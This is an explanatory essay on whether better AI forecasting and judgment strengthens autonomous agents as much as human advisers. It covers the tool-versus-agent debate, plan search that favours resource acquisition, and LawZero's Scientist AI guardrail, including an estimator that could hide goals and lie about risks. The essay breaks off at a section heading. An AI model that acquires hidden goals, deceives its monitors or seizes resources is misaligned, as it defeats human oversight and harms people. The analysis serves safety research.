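# Whether better AI judgment helps advisers and autonomous agents equally

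## What the argument claims and what judgment consists of

AI can advise a person who then decides, or it can make the decision and act on it. Some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI want to improve the advice quickly, so that humans are better equipped by the time autonomous systems become powerful. The fungibility argument against this plan is that forecasting, weighing options and deliberating are general abilities, so any gain in them also makes autonomous systems better planners.

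Mantic, a London startup, wants to provide businesses and governments with forecasts of supply chain disruptions and geopolitical shocks (UKTN, *AI startup that 'predicts' world events emerges from stealth with £3m*, 2025). In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026), the company describes training gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) anyone can download, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before that date?" An official could use the model's probability that one country will attack another this year to decide whether to evacuate an embassy. Someone could also put the same weights, without retraining them, inside a scaffold, which is ordinary code that feeds a model observations and turns its outputs into actions. The code could give the model each morning's news, collect its probabilities,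 and use them to place trades or move a political campaign's advertising budget.

Companies already come close to this double use. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking FutureSearch's forecasting system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The answer cost $8, took five minutes, and was 7%, with 212 sources. FutureSearch also claims to be beating the stock market. A competing system from Preseen estimated 8.8% for the same question, and Preseen's founder says its AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months.

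An *adviser* is an AI system whose output goes to a person, who then decides. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions itself over many steps. The same weights can serve as either, since the two differ in where the output goes. A *predictor* only outputs probabilities of events. A skill is *fungible* if it is as valuable in one use as in another, so that a gain made for one use is available to the other.

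The argument bears on a current proposal, "differential AI development", which means speeding up helpful applications, including forecasting systems, ahead of dangerous capabilities. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends this approach. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours takes a similar position in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, and hopes a few hundred people will work on such tools. It also warns that systems that are very good at forecasting might boost AI planning, and that AI systems that excel at planning might disempower people. If a better adviser is automatically a better agent, it may be impossible to speed up the helpful applications without also speeding up the dangerous capabilities.

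### Forecasting, weighing and deliberating

From here on, "judgment" covers forecasting what will happen, weighing options against aims, and deliberating about which considerations matter. People often fail to distinguish these, and the fungibility argument may hold for one but not another.

Mantic trains one part of judgment, forecasting, which means estimating how likely a given event is to happen by a given date. One measure of forecasting is *calibration*, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

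For weighing, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use the example of a bank that has to approve or refuse a credit card transaction. A fraud detector gives the bank a probability that the transaction is fraudulent. The bank still needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through. In the standard theory of choice, the bank should take the action x with the highest expected utility,

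Σ P(θ | s) · u(x, θ),

where θ is the true state (honest or fraudulent), s is the detector's signal, and *utility*, u, is a number for how good or bad an outcome is by the lights of whoever the decision is for. Some invented figures show how much hangs on u. Say that approving a fraud costs the bank 200 and refusing an honest customer costs 10. The bank should then refuse whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 10/210, or about 5%. If refusing an honest customer costs 50, because insulted customers leave, the threshold rises to 50/250, or 20%. A transaction with a 10% chance of fraud gets refused in one bank and approved in the other, on an identical forecast.

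Agrawal and colleagues use "judgment" to mean only working out these payoffs, a much narrower sense than the one used here. They assume that judgment takes time and effort, requires human understanding, and "is not a prediction problem".

Deliberating is needed when several considerations compete for attention. Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *Good judgement and its components*, imagines someone deciding whether to publish a catchy advert that contains a minor inaccuracy. The person has a rule against lying, a rule in favour of snappy adverts, a gut feeling about how the public will react, a spreadsheet model of that reaction, and advice from both a partner and a marketer. They have to decide how much weight to give each of these and when to stop thinking about it. Cotton-Barratt thinks people nearly always set such weights by rule of thumb, because nobody has time to build a theory of how far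 to trust every source.

### Whether judgment is only prediction plus values

The argument would be simplest if judgment were only prediction plus a set of values. Every improvement in judgment that didn't change the values would then be an improvement in prediction, and an agent could combine the better predictions with whatever aims it had.

Linch (2020) posted the question *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. One respondent, weeatquince, estimated that forecasting makes up perhaps 1% of good judgment and listed nearly forty other ingredients, from setting an agenda to knowing whom to trust. Linch replied that more than a dozen of them looked like forecasting. Forecasters also have to know whom to trust, when an analogy holds, and how to look for evidence against a favoured view. The list probably includes too much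 in any case; *Collection of definitions of “good judgement”* calls it much too broad.

One can push the reduction further than Linch did. If actions are good or bad because of their consequences, then choosing well means predicting each option's consequences and comparing them by one's values. Even picking the right question to study becomes a forecast of which answers would change one's actions.

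Others in the exchange disagreed. Stefan Schubert pointed out that forecasting is about knowledge, while the dictionary's sense of judgment includes making good decisions. Michael St Jules argued that deciding which problems deserve effort is not a forecasting problem, and that forecasting does not apply to questions in normative ethics or about consciousness. One could forecast what experts will say about consciousness, but experts can be wrong. A user called rorty noted that economists separate prediction from weighing tradeoffs. About three weeks later, Linch answered the original question by dividing judgment into forming good enough *world models* (models of how situations change, including in response to actions) and making good decisions based on them. Linch now thought that forecasting skill is directly relevant only to the world models.

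Benjamin Todd's definition in 80,000 Hours' *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it* (2020) falls between the camps. He describes judgment as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions", which is close to forecasting, but he also includes picking the right questions. He expects people who improve at forecasting to improve in general judgment too.

The reduction is right about an ideal decision-maker. Given correct probabilities for every consequence of every option, and a complete utility function, only arithmetic remains. Real decision-makers have neither those probabilities nor a fully worked-out utility function. They need forecasts of what would follow from each option, but they take only one, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others against outcomes. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) have since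 split their notion of judgment into "payoff judgment" and "opportunity judgment", which is the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving. A person with excellent forecasts and clear values can still fail to think of the best option.

This weakens the fungibility argument less than it may seem to, because agents also have to notice opportunities and decide when to stop thinking. A skill can be distinct from prediction and still be just as useful to an agent. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Good judgement and its components* points to a more relevant difference. The commenter wrote that someone who makes good decisions makes choices that they themselves will like, whereas someone with good judgment tends to make choices that the commenter will like. An adviser has to work with the aims of the person it advises, but an agent can be highly competent without ever learning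 what those aims are. The same commenter listed self-control as a further component. Accurate forecasting doesn't guarantee this ability to act on one's own judgment when short-term drives pull the other way.

### The training signal from resolved questions

The argument has become more pressing because developers can now train forecasting, one part of judgment, without a long wait for events to happen. A language model's training data ends at a certain date, and *OpenForecaster*, another LessWrong post, explains that everything after that date can serve as the future. Developers turn events from the months since into questions whose answers they already have. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) drew its questions from a prediction market. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates them in bulk from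 daily news, and *Future-as-Label* (2026) likewise uses resolved real-world outcomes as the reward.

Mantic's version works like this. The model receives a question with a summary of research on it and produces eight separate answers, each ending in a probability. The training program scores every answer with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Training then makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring answers more likely. The score rewards honesty about uncertainty: a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. On the benchmark ForecastBench, specialised AI forecasters now score 68.8 against 68.9 for the typical "superforecaster", a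 person with an outstanding record, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

In the newest systems, the reward shapes how the model does its research as well as the forecast it gives. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, train a model that writes its own search queries, opens articles and runs code before forecasting. They show mathematically that its shortfall from the best possible forecast splits into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misreading the evidence it had. The reward trains the model to reduce both gaps. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, found that a model trained this way became better calibrated while its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Knowing when to stop searching is part of deliberation, and any agent that does research can use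 this skill.

This signal provides no information about weighing, because the outcome shows whether the strait was closed but not how much the closure mattered to a shipping firm or a government. A developer who reports a gain in AI judgment based on resolved questions has therefore shown only a gain in forecasting and some skill at finding evidence.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Better judgment also helps agents" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. They differ in how much *transfer* they assume (how much training on one kind of task improves performance on another) and in what they imply about the resulting benefit.

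- **(a)** Some of a gain in judgment transfers to agents.
- **(b)** All of it does.
- **(c)** Agents benefit at least as much as advised people, so better judgment gives human augmentation no relative advantage.

The worry that 80,000 Hours states depends only on (a), as does its reply that some speedup of dangerous capabilities could be worth it if the tools help people enough. An objector needs (c) to show that differential development doesn't bring the relative advantage it is supposed to.

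A small model with invented numbers shows how one claim can be true while another is false. Suppose training lets an adviser recommend the right option in 10 more cases out of every 100. The person's benefit depends on *uptake*, how far a person changes a decision in response to advice. The model simplifies uptake to the share of those better recommendations that the person follows. The agent's benefit depends on how much of the gain transfers to the agent and how often it successfully carries out the option it picks.

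| Share of gain that transfers | Agent carries out its choice | Person's uptake | Extra successes, agent | Extra successes, person | Claims that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 80% | 2.5 | 8 | (a) |
| All | 50% | 80% | 5 | 8 | (a), (b) |
| All | 90% | 30% | 9 | 3 | (a), (b), (c) |
| Half | 90% | 30% | 4.5 | 3 | (a), (c) |

If half the gain transfers to an unreliable agent, (a) is true but (b) and (c) are false. If all of it transfers, (b) becomes true, but the advised person still benefits more, because an agent that botches half its plans wastes half of its better choices. So (c) does not follow from (b). Nor does (c) require (b), because a reliable agent that gets half the gain benefits more than a person who ignores most of the adviser's recommendations. A critic of the fungibility argument who proves that transfer is incomplete has therefore refuted (b) but not (c).

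In the model, the agent and the person make the same number of decisions, although in practice an agent may make thousands while an official makes one. The recommendation is also the only thing the person can gain. Harford thinks forecasts are often valuable as much for the process of making them as for the number. Scenario planning makes experts and decision-makers think through awkward possibilities together, and Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An official who buys a probability for $8 misses these benefits.

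The person's role also changes as the forecasts improve. In Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 model, better prediction and the human work of finding payoffs are complements, provided the payoffs are not too hard to find. In complex settings, the effect of better prediction on the importance of that human work depends heavily on whether better prediction allows the decision to be automated. A bank with a poor fraud detector needs staff to look at doubtful transactions. Once the detector is good enough, the bank can fix its thresholds in advance and let the software refuse cards by itself, which turns the detector from an adviser into part of an agent.

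## The case that an adviser and an agent make the same calculation

An adviser and an agent may work out an answer in the same way and differ only in what they do with it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this comparison in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that wanted to build AI with safe goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. The adviser, which Karnofsky calls a "tool", calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given its data, and then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's consequences and other high-scoring actions. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

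Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought very capable AI could also work this way and would be far safer than an agent, because if programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show Jeopardy!, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

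The fungibility argument relies on the same fact for the opposite purpose. If programmers can leave the execution out, they can also put it back, and the resulting agent has every improvement they made to the calculation.

### Turning a tool into an agent

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed this a year earlier by email. Karnofsky wrote out the tool as a program of a few lines. The program builds a utility function from the user's request and predicts the outcome of every possible action. Its last line reports the action with the highest utility. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to get an agent by adding a main loop that uses the predictor to maximise an explicit utility function. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely."

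Tallinn had in mind something like a program that repeatedly works out which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky doubted that something that can only send packets would accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person. His doubt concerns how well the agent could carry out its plans; the agent would still choose them as well as the tool does. He also accepted that the tool would be enormously dangerous, since it would help its user get whatever the user wanted.

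In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), written for the Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky said the two designs' "insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides". He noted that someone who can optimise sales for an orange company can also do it for a banana company. He was arguing that both designs need the same safety specialists, but the similarity matters just as much for capabilities. He listed four parts of Karnofsky's program that still had to be explained: how it would understand what the user wants, model the world, find good actions without trying them all, and explain the plan to the user. An agent also needs a world model, a planner and a utility function, though not necessarily the user's, so only the explanation is specific to advising.

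It is hard to explain a recommendation so that the user can judge it. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, expects an efficient plan for a large goal to look like a list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type. The user couldn't judge it without a good summary, and Armstrong thinks writing one is nearly the entire problem. He also describes how advice could turn into control even if the AI has no preferences. Almost any plan goes better if a very capable AI oversees it, so an adviser that ranks plans by their chance of success will favour those that keep bringing the user back for more advice.

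In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI. He had since concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, but he did not withdraw the distinction.

### Why people may prefer agents

Even if a tool AI is possible, its owners may want to turn it into an agent. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that the incentive is economic, since people who ask for directions want to arrive and most would be happy not to drive. Human review also takes time. If it takes up half the time a high-frequency trading system needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software would only double the system's speed. As the software improves, its owner gains more by removing the human reviewer.

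Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Yudkowsky adds that most software already acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without showing the driver a suggestion.

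Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. Acting also often improves the answer, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more from the same resources. The forecasters that write their own search queries and run code before stating a probability already have some of this freedom.

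Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. A tool could treat its data as fixed and, if more data would help, tell the user what to collect and why. Once experience showed that particular kinds of request were safe, people could stop reviewing them. This keeps a person in charge but is slower, which Branwen expects to be a competitive disadvantage.

Branwen compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so the comparison doesn't show that a given improvement to a forecasting system will improve any particular agent. But it does give developers who only want an excellent adviser a reason to let that adviser act in small ways, which makes it harder to improve advice without also improving agents.

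### Danger in the search for plans

A more radical version of the argument applies even if nobody builds the agent. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post by Raemon, paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and ranking plans only by effectiveness does not favor those that respect them.

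The trouble arises before anyone has chosen or executed a plan, so an adviser that honestly searches for what would work faces the same trouble as an agent. The user could inspect each plan and reject the harmful ones, but Raemon doubts that people can reliably identify them, and expects that they would have to read a great many plans to find a good one. If Raemon is right, an adviser that gets better at finding powerful plans becomes more dangerous even if its weights are never used in an agent.

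Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the argument proves too much. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess, where programs search through moves and evaluate the consequences without producing plans to seize resources. Something about the harder tasks must make the difference, and Ngo asked what it was and why curing cancer should count as dangerous.

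One commenter suggested that safety depends on how difficult a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, a proof is difficult but isolated, and founding a company is difficult and involves the world at every step. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at one particular level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Others answered that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be unsafe even at chess, since it might drug its opponent to win. Ngo agreed, but he was asking how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would have to be. Evolution selected humans strongly for agency and hardly at all for abstract thought, so he expected that much less agentic systems could beat us at many intellectual tasks.

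The objection is weaker for judgment than for mathematics. Advice to a government on a trade dispute is heavily entangled with the world, since a good plan has to account for how other people will respond. But Wentworth's argument applies to systems that search for plans, and a forecaster that puts the chance of a port closure at 6% has not searched for any. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, relies on this difference between predicting and searching for plans. The remaining question is how much work it takes to turn a predictor into a planner.

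### A predictor plus a loop is a planner

For an ideal agent, very little. Like the bank deciding on a card payment, it picks the action with the highest expected utility,

Σ P(o | do a) · u(o),

where P(o | do a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. A predictor that can answer "What happens if I do this?" supplies the probabilities. A short program can then list the actions, ask the predictor about each, multiply the probabilities by the utilities, and keep the action with the highest total. If the program shows the result to a person, it is an adviser. If it executes the action, observes what happens and starts again, it is an agent.

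Suppose a factory has to decide each week whether to book a backup supplier. In this invented example, each cost is the extra expense compared with the best choice in hindsight. An unneeded backup costs 10, and a supply failure without a backup costs 100. If the probability of failure is p, booking has an expected cost of 10(1 − p) and not booking has an expected cost of 100p. The factory should book whenever p exceeds 10/(10 + 100), or about 0.091.

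A forecasting system puts the risk at 12%, so it advises booking. After further training, it corrects the risk to 6% and advises against booking. If 6% is right, booking costs 9.4 on average and not booking costs 6, so the correction saves 3.4. The saving is the same if a program places the orders itself, because it compares the same number with the same threshold.

Costs also affect the adviser and the agent in the same way. If an uncovered failure costs 300, the threshold drops to 10/(10 + 300), or about 3.2%, and both go back to booking at 6%. The correction from 12% to 6% is now worth nothing to either of them, since both figures are above the threshold.

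The "do" in the formula refers to the effect of booking a backup. Systems trained on resolved questions learn which events tend to go together. Managers tend to book backups when they already suspect trouble, so the records may show more failures in weeks with a booking. A program that mistook this correlation for causation would conclude that booking backups causes failures. A comment on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* raises a subtler version of the problem. The predictor could estimate what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the computer recommends it. The two can differ when people react to the recommendation.

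A system that only predicts events therefore can't yet plan, even when it runs in a loop. The same limit applies to giving advice, because a manager who asks "Should I book?" needs to know the effect of booking just as much as an agent does. Training that teaches a system the effects of actions makes it more useful for both advising and acting, while learning only which events occur together isn't enough for either.

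### Capable agents must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent reliably reaches many different multi-step goals, its behaviour must contain enough information to reconstruct a predictive model of its environment. Such an agent therefore can't be just a large collection of learned reflexes that never represents what its actions lead to. Better forecasting would be of little use to an agent of that kind.

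The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, that the rules don't change over time, and that the agent can see the complete state. The agent is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences.

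The theorem requires the agent's chance of success on every goal of up to n steps to be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to an ideal agent. If δ is 0.1 and an ideal agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. It doesn't need coherent preferences or any particular architecture.

Richens and colleagues can extract the model just by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose a delivery robot uses a lift that jams on 30% of its trips, a figure the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: make ten trips with at most r jams, or make ten with more than r. The robot has to commit to one of these with its first action. Since it can't influence the jams, it is in effect betting on how many there will be.

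When r is 2, the chance of at most two jams is 38%, so a competent robot bets on more than two. When r is 3, the chance of at most three jams is 65%, and the robot bets on at most three. The point where it switches tells the experimenter that the lift jams on roughly three trips in ten. Similar bets for every state, action and result recover the whole model. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

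|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.0075 if it can handle 10,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. At a true probability of 0.01 and 101 steps, the bound is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know very little about unlikely disasters, which are often what people most want forecast.

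The method was also tested on agents that broke its assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because it has to identify the action most likely to work but doesn't have to estimate how likely that is. A system can therefore make excellent isolated choices without any forecasting ability that anyone could extract.

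*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The theorem also holds for agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin for every either-or goal, so nothing could be learned from its choices. The paper also shows that the model can be recovered using much simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences, and that the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

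The extension to agents that can't see the complete state is odder because it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. After its first choice, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world, and a penalty for delay might make the result false. The extension is therefore weaker support for the claim that real agents need good models than its title suggests.

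Together, the loop and the theorem strongly suggest that forecasting is a skill for agents as well as advisers. Planning consists mostly of predicting the effects of actions, and a sufficiently general agent must already contain a predictor that does this. But Richens and colleagues point out that they have proved only that the predictor exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The predictor also covers only the agent's own environment. A warehouse robot can be superb at its job without containing any information about elections, so a better election forecaster would not help it.

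### Better evidence for any decision-maker

The most general support for fungibility is a theorem on comparing sources of evidence, which the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. In Blackwell's sense, one source is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first would reproduce the second. He proved that this holds exactly when every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the first source, whatever their prior beliefs, available actions and utilities.

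One direction of the theorem is easy to see. Anyone with the better source could add the noise themselves and act as if they had only the worse one, so the better source can't leave them worse off. The theorem applies equally to a manager and a trading program.

If supply to the factory fails in 10% of weeks, a manager with no other information should always book a backup, at an average cost of 9 a week. A warning system that catches 80% of failures and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other weeks reduces the cost to 2.9. If a faulty connection reverses one message in five, the cost rises to 5.5. If an uncovered failure instead costs 300, the manager pays 6.9 with the clean warnings and 9 with the faulty ones, which are no longer reliable enough to justify skipping a backup. The clean warnings are better in both cases, and Blackwell's theorem guarantees that they would not be worse than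 the faulty ones under any other set of costs.

A better forecasting score doesn't guarantee a gain of this kind. For example, there might be four equally common types of week, with failure risks of 6%, 12%, 40% and 60%. Forecaster A can tell the 6% weeks from the 12% weeks, but gives 50% for both riskier types. Forecaster B can tell the 40% weeks from the 60% weeks, but gives 9% for both safer types. B has the better Brier score, because confusing 40% with 60% is a larger error than confusing 6% with 12%.

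Yet A is more useful to the factory when an uncovered failure costs 100. Both forecasters lead it to book in the risky weeks, but only A leads it to book in weeks with a 12% risk of failure, when booking costs 8.8 on average and not booking costs 12. Someone who should act only when the risk exceeds 45% would benefit only from B's forecasts. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank the two forecasters because neither one's output is a noisy version of the other's.

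This limits how much the theorem supports the fungibility argument. An adviser and an agent that face the same decision with the same utilities gain equally from a better forecast. If they face different decisions, a better average score could help one of them a great deal and the other not at all.

### What these results assume

The expected-utility formula and Blackwell's theorem describe ideal decision-makers, who always take the action with the highest expected utility. A manager may ignore a forecast of a 6% chance of failure because the last failure was so unpleasant, and a language model may fail to act on its own predictions. Both can therefore lose some of the benefit of a better forecast, and the mathematics doesn't imply that people and models lose the same share.

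The loop is also practical only if search takes little computation. That is true when the only options are to book or not to book. But an agent with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, and a program that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Yudkowsky notes that even Google Maps doesn't check every route.

His best example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can predict exactly what a given sequence of turns will do, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to develop an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. An agent can have flawless forecasts and still not find a good plan. A person who asks an adviser to compare two options has already found the options, so a better forecast can help straight away. This advantage disappears if the person also wants the adviser to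 come up with the options.

Finally, the calculation starts from utilities that somebody has already worked out. Suppose the adviser correctly puts the risk of failure at 6% but assumes that an uncovered failure costs 100, when it would cost this manager 300. The adviser recommends against booking, even though not booking has an expected cost of 18 and booking would have cost 9.4. An agent whose programmer entered 300 makes the right choice with the same forecast. The adviser could correct the advice by asking the manager what a failure costs, but not by forecasting more accurately.

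## The case that gains in judgment can be steered towards advice

Someone can accept that an adviser and an agent make the same calculation and still hope that improving it will mostly benefit people. The nonprofit LawZero wants to build a system that predicts extremely well but never acquires goals of its own. Others would prioritise improving the kinds of judgment that help people more than they help dangerous systems.

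### Raising intelligence without goals

LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a system called Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three parts. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another and act accordingly. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three, and LawZero wants to increase only intelligence.

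LawZero is concerned that AI could acquire goals that nobody chose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces such goals to two stages of current training. A language model first learns to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that human raters like, which favours answers that influence the rater over answers that are merely true.

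If the internet filled up with pages stating that the Earth is flat, a model trained on them would tend to repeat the claim. LawZero would start by rewriting each page as a record of who claimed what, and when. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but a record that Ptolemy wrote it is true. Measurements, proofs and the results of running programs keep a plain factual form. The system also uses this form for hypotheses, so whenever a record contains a claim, the system has to estimate the probability that the claim itself is true.

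In an invented example, a bridge has a 10% chance of being unsafe. An engineer would write "This bridge is unsafe" for 90% of unsafe bridges and 5% of safe ones, so her report raises the probability that it is unsafe to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. A rival builder would write the same sentence whether or not the bridge was safe, so his articles provide no evidence, even if he publishes a thousand. A model trained to continue text would become more likely to repeat the sentence after training on those thousand articles. Bengio and colleagues have specified what this rewriting, which they call *contextualization*, must achieve, but they have not so far specified an algorithm that does it.

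The next requirement is that the training signal must not let anything that happens after a version goes into use affect that version or the choice between versions. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariance*. Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail within a month, and a high number could start a run on the bank. If developers kept whichever version had the best record after publication, they might select one that announces 95% and so causes the failure it predicted. LawZero rules this out by training on a fixed set of data, although later events can enter the data for a future training run.

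The system may still predict the effects of its own forecasts. During training, LawZero would ask how likely the bank would be to fail if the published figure were 5%, and if it were 95%. Fornasiere and colleagues consider it an open problem to ensure that the answers to such hypothetical questions are accurate.

Mantic's training on resolved questions meets part of this requirement. The events were over before the model gave its answers, so no forecast could change them. But Mantic starts from a language model trained on ordinary text, and LawZero expects models to pick up human drives from such text.

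### An estimator that checks a generator

A system that only outputs probabilities can't come up with ideas, so Scientist AI has a *generator*, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an *estimator*, which assigns probabilities to them. If someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the generator might sketch a proof. The estimator then assesses the steps, and this can justify much more confidence than a direct guess would.

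Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can produce misleading or self-serving arguments without doing much harm, as long as the estimator recognises that their steps are improbable. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this arrangement to a long tradition in computer science of pairing a powerful but untrusted prover with a limited but trustworthy verifier.

Before releasing an answer, a scaffold gets two probabilities of some specified harm from the estimator, one if the answer goes out and one if it doesn't. It converts both to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the first exceeds the second by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would block an answer that raises the risk of harm from 1% to 5%, a difference of 1.65, but release one that raises it from 1% to 2%, a difference of 0.70. Companies could use the same check as a guardrail on the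 actions of other AI agents they don't trust.

The check fails if the estimator itself has hidden goals and lies about the risks. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous estimator, meaning one whose chance of causing a specified serious harm, even behind the guardrail, exceeds a set threshold:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any group with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most 1 in a million estimators is dangerous at any level of error, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000.

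Those figures are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply the real ones. R may be small because a harmful scheme would require the estimator to understate risks many times, in ways that fit together, and few estimators would do that by chance. C may be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards an estimator for what its answers bring about. Both arguments are plausible, but the safety of an actual system depends on whether they hold.

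### What the guarantees leave open

The guarantees concern what the estimator, called the Predictor, might do on its own initiative. They do not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor or the safety of any agent built on it. Bengio and colleagues write in their abstract that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

Bengio went further in an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026. He said that once an honest predictor exists, one can ask it how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. By asking this about many actions, "you can actually just produce a policy out of it", meaning a rule for choosing actions. Bengio acknowledged that the world is demanding agents, and LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agentic version of Scientist AI.

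This is the predictor in a loop from the previous section. Scientist AI would suit that loop better than today's forecasters do, because LawZero wants it to predict what would happen *if someone took an action*, not just which events tend to go together. Contextualized data and consequence-invariant training don't make those predictions less useful to a program that orders from backup suppliers than to the factory's manager.

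If LawZero succeeds, it will have shown that a predictor needn't acquire goals of its own. That wouldn't settle whether an agent that gets its goals elsewhere could use the predictions, and LawZero assumes in its own plans that one could. Fornasiere and colleagues also accept that scaffolding or further training can easily give a goal to a language model that only models text.

They would deal with misuse by restricting access. The public could ask questions only in the plain factual form, not about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. A strict version of that rule would also stop a trade official from asking how a rival government will respond to a tariff. Allowing such questions would make the system useful to the official again, but equally useful to a program planning a lobbying campaign. The restriction controls who can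 ask what, and it would be needed because the skill is useful for both advice and autonomous action.

### Criticism from outside LawZero

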